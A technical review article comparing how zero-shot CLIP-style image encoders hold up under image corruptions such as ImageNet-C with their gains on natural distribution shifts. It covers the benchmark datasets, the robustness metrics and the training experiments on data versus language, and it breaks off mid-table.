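# Corruption robustness of zero-shot CLIP-style encoders compared with their gains on natural distribution shifts

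## Zero-shot encoders, two kinds of distribution shift, and how robustness is scored

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a list of classes. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million for training and 50,000 for validation. A model's clean accuracy is the share of validation images it classifies correctly. Most models do worse on pictures that differ from ImageNet's. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, and a model is robust if it keeps much of its accuracy when the shift occurs.

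Distribution shifts come in two broad kinds. A natural shift is a test set of newly collected, unmodified images, such as paintings of the ImageNet classes or objects photographed from odd angles. A corruption is an algorithmic change to an existing image, such as added noise or blur. CLIP-style encoders, which learn from pairs of images and texts found on the web, lose far less accuracy on natural shifts than models trained on ImageNet labels. Whether they have the same advantage on corruptions depends partly on how researchers built the test sets and which robustness score they report.

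### Contrastive training and zero-shot classification

CLIP-style encoders are named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced at OpenAI in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder is either a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The text encoder is a Transformer like those used in language models. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, which a learned linear map then projects into a space shared by images and text. The resulting vectors are called embeddings.

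Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million image-text pairs from public internet sources as training data. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms and took at most 20,000 pairs per term to limit how much common subjects outnumbered rare ones.

Training proceeds in batches of N pairs; for CLIP, N was 32,768. The encoders embed all N images and all N texts, and the program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Of the N² combinations, N are true pairs and N² − N are mismatches. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatches. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image i and text j, and k is a scale factor that the model also learns, the quantity to minimise is

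$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{k s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{k s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{k s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{k s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the right text for image i, among all texts in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the right image for text i. Matching whole captions to images is easier than predicting captions word by word, and Radford and colleagues chose it for efficiency. The switch made zero-shot learning of ImageNet about four times faster.

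The only change Radford and colleagues made to CLIP's training images was a random square crop. They added no artificial noise, blur or colour changes, so any resistance CLIP has to these corruptions comes from something else, such as the variety of the web images or the architecture.

After training, the encoder can classify images without having seen any labelled examples from the target dataset. This is zero-shot classification, and it takes four steps:

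1. Put each class name into a short text, or prompt. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, give "A photo of a large {label}" as an example.
2. Embed the prompts with the text encoder. CLIP's usual setup has 80 prompts per class, which it combines into a single embedding for that class.
3. Embed the image with the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each class embedding, and pick the class with the highest value.

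The model predicts the class c that maximises $\cos(v(x), t_c)$, where $v(x)$ is the embedding of image x and $t_c$ is the embedding of class c. If a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.29 with the embedding for "golden retriever", 0.26 with "Labrador retriever" and 0.17 with "teapot", the model predicts "golden retriever". Corrupting the image changes only the image embedding, and it causes an error when the change gives another class the highest similarity.

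With this procedure, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any ImageNet training examples. A supervised model instead learns a fixed set of output weights for each class from labelled ImageNet images.

### Collecting the natural shifts

Five test sets recur in the literature on CLIP, and they differ from ImageNet in quite different ways.

ImageNet-V2 is the closest to the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could. They took Flickr images uploaded in a similar period and gave Amazon Mechanical Turk workers the same kind of task, picking out the images that show a given class. They then sampled ten images per class, matching how often workers had selected the original validation images. Accuracy on the resulting 10,000 images was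 11 to 14 points lower than on the original set across a wide range of models. The drop depended heavily on the sampling method. When they instead took the ten images per class that workers selected most often, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original set.

ImageNet-R, where the R stands for renditions, changes the style of the picture. The instructions for ImageNet had told annotators to leave out paintings and drawings. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected renditions by searching, mainly on Flickr, for class names together with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Mechanical Turk workers and then graduate students checked the results, and the final set has 30,000 images in 200 of the ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions, compared with 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet images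 from the same classes.

ImageNet-Sketch is narrower in style but covers all 1,000 classes. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) ran black-and-white Google image searches for "sketch of" followed by the class name and removed irrelevant results by hand. They aimed for 50 images per class and made up shortfalls with flipped and rotated copies, so a few of the images are modified. ImageNet-R includes drawings from this set, so good scores on both are not fully independent evidence.

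ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs chosen because ResNet-50 failed on them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded images for 200 classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, and discarded every image that a pair of ResNet-50 classifiers got right or nearly right. They also limited how often the same misclassification could appear, and selected clear, single-class images by hand. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads shrank to 8,925 after the model filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated misclassifications, and 80 in the final set. The full dataset has 7,500 images, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy on it at about 90%.

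For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers supply images with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, to stop models from recognising objects by their usual surroundings. Model performance dropped by 40 to 45% relative to other benchmarks. The set has no training images because, as the researchers are quoted in TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019), collecting training and test data separately may avoid correlations between the two that large models can exploit.

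ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover 200 ImageNet classes, and ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so careful comparisons measure clean accuracy on the same classes as the shifted set. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the new images with the effect of having fewer classes to choose from.

### Building ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C, the main corruption benchmark, needed no new photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 algorithms to them, in four families:

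| Family | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of these corruptions imitate problems that occur in real photographs. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and motion blur when the camera moves quickly. Each type has five levels of severity, from barely visible to extreme, which makes 75 altered versions of every validation image. Where possible, the algorithm also varies the corruption from image to image, so the fog pattern, for example, is different in each picture.

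Unlike the natural sets, ImageNet-C has a clean version of every corrupted image, with the same object, pose, background and label, so a loss of accuracy can only come from the change in the pixels. The limitation is that all the content comes from ImageNet. For a supervised model, only the image quality differs from its training data, while a zero-shot encoder has to handle both the corruption and a dataset whose labels it never trained on.

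Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions and to say so clearly if they did. They provided four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for development. Scores from different papers are not always comparable. ImageNet-C images are stored as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the noise images are slightly compressed, whereas some groups generate the corruptions in memory. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also notes that papers have used slightly different pipelines for the benchmark.

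### Scores for corruption robustness

The plainest score is corruption accuracy, the average accuracy over the 15 types and five severities. Corruption error is 100% minus that. Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred a weighted version, because some corruptions are harder than others. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error of model f on corruption c at severity s. They divide by the error of AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012, and average the result to obtain the mean corruption error:

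$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Papers usually give mCE as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. SqueezeNet, a very small network, scored 104.4. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that, averaged over corruption types, its error is 76.7% of AlexNet's, not that it gets 76.7% of corrupted images wrong. Because each error is divided by AlexNet's, cutting the error by 10 points improves the score more on a corruption that AlexNet handled fairly well than on one where it nearly always failed.

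Neither score separates resistance to corruption from general accuracy. A better classifier will usually do better on blurred images too, simply because it does better on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich saw this in their own results and added a relative mCE, in which each error is replaced by its increase over the model's clean error:

$$\text{Relative mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

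ResNet-50 scored 105.0 by this measure. It made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rose slightly more than AlexNet's from clean to corrupted images.

Retention is a simpler way to express the same concern. It is corruption accuracy divided by clean accuracy, so a model that falls from 80% to 50% retains 62.5%.

### Effective and relative robustness

The measures that dominate the debate about CLIP come from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They work for natural shifts and corruptions alike. The idea is to ask how well a model does on the shifted set compared with what its clean accuracy would lead one to expect. If $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is the clean accuracy of model f and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted set, then its effective robustness is

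$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here β is a trend fitted to baseline models. Taori and colleagues used 78 "standard" models, trained only on the usual ImageNet training set with no technique meant to improve robustness. A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

Accuracies cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and a straight line through them fits poorly near the ends. Taori and colleagues therefore fit the line after a logit transformation, $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near both limits:

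$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x)) = a\cdot\mathrm{logit}(x) + b$$

Recht and colleagues had earlier used the probit, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The two curves have a similar shape. Recht and colleagues also showed how a straight line on this scale could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty d, normally distributed over the test set with mean μ and variance σ², and each model has a skill s, so that it classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-d)$. Averaging over the images gives

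$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

The right-hand side is linear in skill on every test set, so the transformed accuracies on any two test sets are linear in each other. The slope depends on how widely difficulty varies within each set, and the offset depends on how much harder one set is on average. Recht and colleagues offered this account as an illustration, not as the true cause. It shows that the method assumes a single number per model, its skill, is enough to determine its accuracy on both sets. That assumption fails for models with effective robustness.

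The trend fits some test sets better than others. On ImageNet-V2 the fit is nearly perfect. On ImageNet-A the trend bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the model used to filter that dataset. Weaker models score close to chance and stronger ones improve rapidly, so Taori and colleagues had to fit that set in two pieces.

Effective robustness alone can flatter a poor model, since a technique might lower accuracy on both test sets and still leave the model above the trend. Taori and colleagues therefore paired it with relative robustness, the plain difference in shifted accuracy between a modified model f′ and the model f from which it derives:

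$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

They held that a useful technique should improve both. A zero-shot encoder does not derive from any supervised model, so anyone computing its relative robustness has to choose a baseline model. Wang, Jia and colleagues, for example, compared each CLIP model with an ImageNet model that had the same type of image encoder.

An invented example shows how the two measures can give opposite results. If the fitted trend on some set of corruptions has a = 1 and b = −ln 4, the corruptions divide the odds of a correct answer by four. A supervised model with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 1 to 1, so the trend predicts 50%. For a zero-shot encoder with 60% clean accuracy, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.375, so the trend predicts 27.3%. Suppose the supervised model scores the predicted 50% and the encoder scores 40%.

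| | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Trend's prediction | Effective robustness | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 62.5% |
| Zero-shot encoder | 60% | 40% | 27.3% | +12.7 points | 66.7% |

The encoder has gained 12.7 points of effective robustness, but its relative robustness is 40 − 50 = −10 points. The supervised model is therefore the better choice for classifying noisy photographs, although the gain in effective robustness is some evidence that image-text training makes a model less sensitive to noise. Two papers could report these same numbers and draw opposite main conclusions, and much of the later disagreement about CLIP is of this kind.

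The example also shows two weaknesses in the scores. Retention varies with clean accuracy even among models exactly on this trend, from 62.5% at 80% clean accuracy to 45.5% at 60%. Effective robustness depends on the curve fitted to the baseline models. A straight line through the trend's values at 70% and 80% clean accuracy, extended down to 60%, would predict 23.7% instead of 27.3%, which would raise the encoder's effective robustness to 16.3 points. The risk of such an error is greatest when the baseline has few models near the clean accuracy of the encoder under test.

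Real models also show this split between effective and relative robustness. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained models, which learn from images with small alterations designed to fool them, on a test set that measures whether predictions stay the same across neighbouring video frames. The models' effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, while their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points.

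### Does robustness to corruptions carry over to natural shifts?

For some years, researchers had used corruptions and other synthetic changes as a proxy for real-world variation. Taori and colleagues tested that practice on 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 86 with a technique meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet. For the models outside the standard group, they asked whether effective robustness on corruptions was correlated with effective robustness on natural shifts.

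Effective robustness to image corruptions correlated weakly or not at all with effective robustness to most natural shifts. The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNet-V2, −0.01 for ObjectNet and 0.35 for ImageNet-R, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. ImageNet-A also showed no correlation. The correlation was higher, at 0.61 and 0.52, for two sets of still frames from videos. For example, one ResNet-50 was trained with both AugMix, which randomly mixes simple image operations, and DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through a deliberately damaged network. It gained 14.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-C, but DeepAugment brought no such gain on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet.

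Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. Some models trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5 points on the sets closest to ImageNet, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection gained nothing. On ImageNet-R, the gains from extra data reached 29.1 points. Taori and colleagues cautioned that the extra images may have included renditions, which would make the test less of a shift for those models than for the rest.

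In the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disagreed with the general conclusion. The same combination of DeepAugment and AugMix cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every technique that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too. But the augmentation methods did little to improve results on photographs of shopfronts from a different country. Pretraining on a larger labelled version of ImageNet improved results on ImageNet-C but barely changed those on ImageNet-R.

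The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Taori and colleagues also found that the DeepAugment model gained 10.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R. When they left out the adversarially trained models and those trained on extra data, the correlation between results on corruptions and on ImageNet-R rose from 0.35 to 0.76. Corruption robustness seems to carry over to natural shifts that also alter texture and fine detail, but not to those that alter viewpoint, setting or the choice of images. One kind of score therefore still can't substitute for the other.

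The weak correlation among ImageNet models gives little basis for predicting how CLIP will perform on ImageNet-C. The 204 models included no zero-shot encoders. Many of them were trained to handle synthetic changes, and the question was whether the benefit carried over to natural images. For CLIP, the question is whether gains on natural images carry over to synthetic corruptions, because its reported advantage over supervised models of equal accuracy is on natural shifts and its training included no artificial noise or blur.

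## Training experiments on the source of the natural-shift gains

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the same seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues used: the five test sets described above and two sets of video frames, Youtube-BB and ImageNet-Vid. On average, a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on these sets as on the ImageNet validation set. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

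The best of them, a Vision Transformer called ViT-L/14@336px, happens to have the same clean accuracy as the ResNet-101:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

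The two models are equally accurate on ImageNet, so the differences between them on the shifted datasets measure the gain in robustness without a fitted curve. The gain on ImageNet-R is almost nine times the gain on ImageNet-V2, partly because the ResNet-101 loses only 11.9 points on ImageNet-V2. CLIP also recovers a smaller share of that loss, roughly half. On ImageNet-Sketch, which covers the same 1,000 classes, the ResNet-101 loses 51 points and CLIP recovers 69% of them. The ImageNet-A figure probably exaggerates CLIP's advantage, because that set contains only images that a ResNet-50, a close relative of the ResNet-101, got wrong.

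Some of the robustness depends on the zero-shot classifier rather than the image encoder. Radford and colleagues kept the encoder unchanged and replaced the text-based classifier with a logistic regression fitted to the ImageNet training images. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2, but it fell on four other sets: by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Most of the effective robustness disappeared. Even a classifier fitted to 16 labelled images per class did worse than the zero-shot classifier under shift, although the two matched on ImageNet.

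Radford and colleagues did not claim to know what caused the gains. A zero-shot model cannot learn patterns that hold only in ImageNet, since it never trains on ImageNet's labels. But CLIP also differs from a supervised model in its large, varied dataset and its use of language, and either could explain the gains.

### Separating five possible causes

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate five possible explanations for CLIP's gains on natural distribution shifts: the size of the training set, its distribution (the kinds of images in it and their proportions), language supervision during training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

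The training experiments did not include a new test of training set size. Taori and colleagues, and later Miller and colleagues, had already trained models on random subsets of a dataset. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets along the same trend, so effective robustness did not change.

To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, and a 2011 release of ImageNet lists their web addresses. The researchers used these addresses to retrieve the titles, descriptions and tags users had given the pictures. Their dataset, ImageNet-Captions, pairs 463,622 images from the standard training set with their original text. The text contains the name of the image's class in 94% of cases.

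Fang and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on these images, once with a text encoder and CLIP's contrastive loss and once as an ordinary classifier on the labels. On most natural shifts, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

The caption-trained models in this comparison were weak. The best had a clean accuracy of 31.5% and scored 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so a difference in robustness would have been hard to detect. Replacing the captions with prompts such as "A photo of a {label}" raised clean accuracy to 50.5% with the same training images and 76.6% with all of ImageNet. These stronger models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers, which is good evidence that the contrastive loss and the text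 encoder do not produce robustness by themselves. The result provides little evidence about the value of detailed captions, because these prompts contain no more information than the labels.

Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing language from training on a dataset where CLIP does become more robust. The dataset, YFCC-15M, has 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. They started with a network trained on the images alone through SimCLR, which teaches a network to give two altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The labels came from a word search of the text, and the network never processed any language.

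| Training on YFCC-15M | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under natural shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were above the trend for ImageNet models. Adding language to ImageNet's images had not increased effective robustness, and removing most of the language from YFCC barely reduced it, so the difference came from the images.

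Fang and colleagues tested the effect of prompts by running over a hundred variations on a trained CLIP model. They changed the templates, the class names and the number of synonyms, and surrounded the class names with random words. Some variations increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing the model's predictions with random guesses had the same effect. Random guessing lowers clean and shifted accuracy by about the same proportion, while the trend predicts a larger proportional drop on shifted images. In the invented example above, a model on the trend scores 80% on clean images and 50% on shifted ones. If it guesses at random on half of all images, its scores fall to about 40% and 25%. The trend predicts only 14.3% on shifted images for a model with 40% clean accuracy, so guessing raises effective robustness by nearly 11 points.

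Three contrastive methods that learn from ImageNet images without text (SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV) also showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded by elimination that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. They described the helpful distribution as "more diverse", but compared only two sources of images and did not measure diversity.

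### Comparing and mixing data sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) widened the comparison to six sources in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each of these:

- YFCC: 15 million pairs from Flickr
- LAION: 15 million pairs drawn at random from a large collection of web images, which its makers had filtered with one of OpenAI's CLIP models
- Conceptual Captions: 12 million web images with their alt-text
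- RedCaps: 12 million pairs from 350 hand-picked sections of Reddit
- Shutterstock: 15 million pairs from the stock-photo site
- WIT: 5 million pairs from Wikipedia

No source was best on every shift. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-V2, all six sources followed the same trend. Wikipedia's carefully curated images did not necessarily give more robustness than sources with minimal filtering.

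Combining two data sources did not give a model the strengths of both. Nguyen and colleagues trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and the resulting trend lay between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave practically the same trend. When they varied the proportions within a fixed total of 15 million, the trend moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave the same trend as training a single model on an equal mixture, so dataset builders can estimate the effect of a mixture without training on it.

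Nguyen and colleagues explained these patterns with a simple mathematical model. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An image is a list of numbers $x = y\theta + \text{noise}$, where θ is a direction that separates the classes. The training set has direction θ, while the two test sets have directions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and signal-to-noise ratios $r_1$ and $r_2$. A linear classifier estimates θ from the training examples. When the number of examples and the length of the lists are both large, its accuracies on the two test sets satisfy

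$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx \frac{r_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{r_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transformation described earlier. The number of training examples and the details of the algorithm affect both sides by the same factor, so they cancel out of the slope. More data moves a model along the line, and only a different training distribution, with a different θ, moves it to another line. Pooling two sources gives a weighted average of their directions, and Nguyen and colleagues proved that the slope then lies between the slopes of the two sources.

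They also proved that, in this model, a classifier trained on data filtered by a more robust classifier is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered data. That might explain why LAION works well. But they noted that nobody had yet shown that OpenAI's CLIP was more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered web data would be.

### From 10 million to 100 million pairs

The six sources each had 5 to 15 million image-text pairs, far fewer than CLIP's 400 million. In an additional experiment for *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million pairs from LAION-5B, a collection of about 5 billion. They kept the total length of training fixed and tested the models zero-shot on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. The tenfold increase in data did not significantly change the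 trend on either set. All the models were much more robust than models trained on ImageNet, especially on ImageNet-Sketch.

This fits the view that distribution matters rather than size, but the range of sizes is limited. Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that testing the effect of size requires much larger differences.

Their main experiments, on fine-tuned models, gave a different result. They pretrained networks on labelled images, fine-tuned them on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras (the iWildCam dataset), and tested them on photographs from cameras in other places. Here the amount of pretraining data affected effective robustness most. Pretraining on 5,000 images was about as good as no pretraining, 25,000 images gave a clear gain, and larger sets gave larger gains. The kind of image mattered much less. Pretraining on ImageNet's inanimate objects gave the same effective robustness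 as pretraining on its animals, although the task was to recognise animals.

After fine-tuning, CLIP models pretrained on YFCC, LAION or OpenAI data all followed the same trend as models pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning had removed the benefit of web data, much as Radford and colleagues had found when they fitted a new classifier to ImageNet's labels. The claim that size leaves effective robustness unchanged is therefore well supported only for zero-shot models on the ImageNet family of test sets.

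### Later tests of diversity and language

Fang and colleagues had credited diversity without varying it directly. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) did vary it in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They started from a set of mostly natural photographs, such as ImageNet-Captions, and added pictures from DomainNet, a collection of labelled images in several styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They held the size of the training set roughly constant and always tested on the same classes in the chosen style. For sketches, zero-shot accuracy depended on the training data as follows:

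| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and all the other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, the other styles, and sketches of some other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Photographs, the other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

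Training on a variety of other styles improved recognition of sketches by over 10 points, even when the model had never trained on a DomainNet sketch, but the model still did worse than when it had trained on sketches of the tested classes. Adding sketches of only some DomainNet classes slightly hurt performance on the others, probably because the model learned a shortcut of treating any sketch as a member of one of the classes it had seen sketched. Adding sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers did not cause this problem and helped a good deal.

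Mixing styles helped here, whereas mixing YFCC with LAION had only averaged their strengths. The two results are compatible because Kempf and colleagues added styles that the original photographs largely lacked, and some helped much more than others. YFCC and LAION are both already broad, so combining them mainly changes the proportions. Diversity in general is thus a poor guide to robustness, which depends on whether the model learns something from the added images that it needs for the test set in question.

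Kempf and colleagues also qualified the finding that language is irrelevant. Supervised classifiers, like CLIP, became more robust as the mixture of styles grew, but CLIP was consistently more robust than they were. Kempf and colleagues suggested that richer captions might be the reason, the possibility that the ImageNet-Captions experiments tested least well.

A second controlled study points the other way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, a method that learns from images without text, on the same 10 million images with the same architecture, then fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's output. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNet-V2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%, so both dropped by about 13 points. This gives Fang and colleagues only limited support, because the linear classifiers learned from labelled images,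 which removes much of CLIP's zero-shot advantage, and because ImageNet-V2 is the shift on which even very different training sets gave the same trend. ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch might have shown a difference, since Liu and colleagues found DINO's embeddings more sensitive to colour and style and CLIP's more sensitive to the type of object.

Changes to the training objective can also raise accuracy under shift. *AspectCLIP* (2026) reports better zero-shot results than earlier methods on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R after adding a loss term that accounts for the many ways a text can describe an image. However, higher accuracy on these datasets does not by itself mean higher effective robustness.

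### Inferences about noise and blur

Radford et al., Fang et al., Nguyen et al. and Ramanujan et al. measured robustness only on natural shifts in these experiments and did not test ImageNet-C. Nguyen et al. explicitly excluded synthetic corruptions such as Gaussian noise and blur. The four studies support the claim that the training distribution produces CLIP's gains on natural shifts. They do not establish that the same distribution helps with corruptions, or that the factors ruled out for natural shifts are unimportant for corruptions.

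In the YFCC comparison, CLIP and the SimCLR-based classifier were about equally robust to natural shifts, but they could easily differ on ImageNet-C because of how their training altered images. CLIP's training altered images only by random cropping. SimCLR's standard recipe also distorts the colours and blurs some of the copies, and it trains the network to ignore these changes. The SimCLR-based classifier, which was trained without language, therefore has the more relevant training for ImageNet-C.

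The ranking of data sources differed between ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, so the best source for either one may not be the best for a corruption such as motion blur.

The mathematical model of Nguyen and colleagues gives a more specific reason for caution, although they did not apply it to corruptions. Adding pure noise to a test set lowers its signal-to-noise ratio but leaves the direction that separates the classes unchanged, so $\theta_2 = \theta_1$. The two cosines cancel and the slope becomes $r_2/r_1$, so in this model no choice of training images can give effective robustness to noise. Blur, by contrast, removes fine detail and so can change the useful direction, which would favour training data that teaches a classifier to rely on coarse shapes. Real image encoders are not linear and can learn to suppress noise, so the formula cannot reliably predict CLIP's results. But it does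 show that a training set can bring large gains on one kind of shift and none on another.

The results on size suggest that, if corruptions follow the same kind of trend, a larger sample from the same source should reduce corruption error by raising accuracy in general, with no gain in effective robustness. On the invented trend used above, a model that improves from 60% to 70% on clean images would improve from 27.3% to 36.8% on corrupted ones. Measuring the corruption accuracy of models trained on LAION sets of different sizes can test this directly.

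Web data may also contain enough noisy and blurred pictures for CLIP to learn from them, which researchers can investigate by removing images similar to the test images from the training data. Kempf and colleagues' experiments with doodles suggest that exposure alone may not be enough. After training on doodles of some classes, a CLIP model recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes but only 1.7% from classes with no doodles in the training data. The image encoder processed doodles largely separately from other pictures, so what the model had learned about a class from photographs and paintings did not carry over to doodles. If corruptions work in the same way, training on blurred photographs of dogs would do little to help CLIP recognise blurred photographs of teapots.

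## Benchmarks that test the same released models on natural shifts and on corruptions

The training experiments on CLIP left out noise and blur, but OpenAI has released several CLIP encoders that anyone can test on ImageNet-C. Wang and colleagues tested the same released encoders on natural shifts and on corruptions. CLIP beat supervised models with the same type of image encoder by 25 to 30 points on ImageNet-R but lost to them by 10 to 16 points on ImageNet-C.

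### The models and test sets in RoZ

The RoZ ("Robustness on Zero-shot") benchmark combines the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues used with three synthetic ones: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and Stylized ImageNet. It also includes adversarial attacks, which differ from corruptions because an attacker chooses the most harmful change. The RoZ paper's headline figure, an average drop of 11.8%, pools the synthetic shifts with these attacks, so it does not measure corruption robustness alone.

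Wang and colleagues tested six CLIP models. Four use ResNet image encoders (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and the enlarged ResNet50x4 and ResNet50x16), and two use Vision Transformers (ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, with patches 32 and 16 pixels wide). All but the two enlarged ResNets have supervised counterparts, which leaves four pairs.

The paired models have the same architecture but not necessarily the same training data. The supervised ViT-B/16 has a clean accuracy of 84.2%, while the original Vision Transformer of that size reached about 78% when trained on ImageNet alone. The supervised transformers were therefore probably pretrained on a larger labelled dataset, although Wang and colleagues describe them simply as ImageNet models.

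### Opposite results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C

| Image encoder | Training | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
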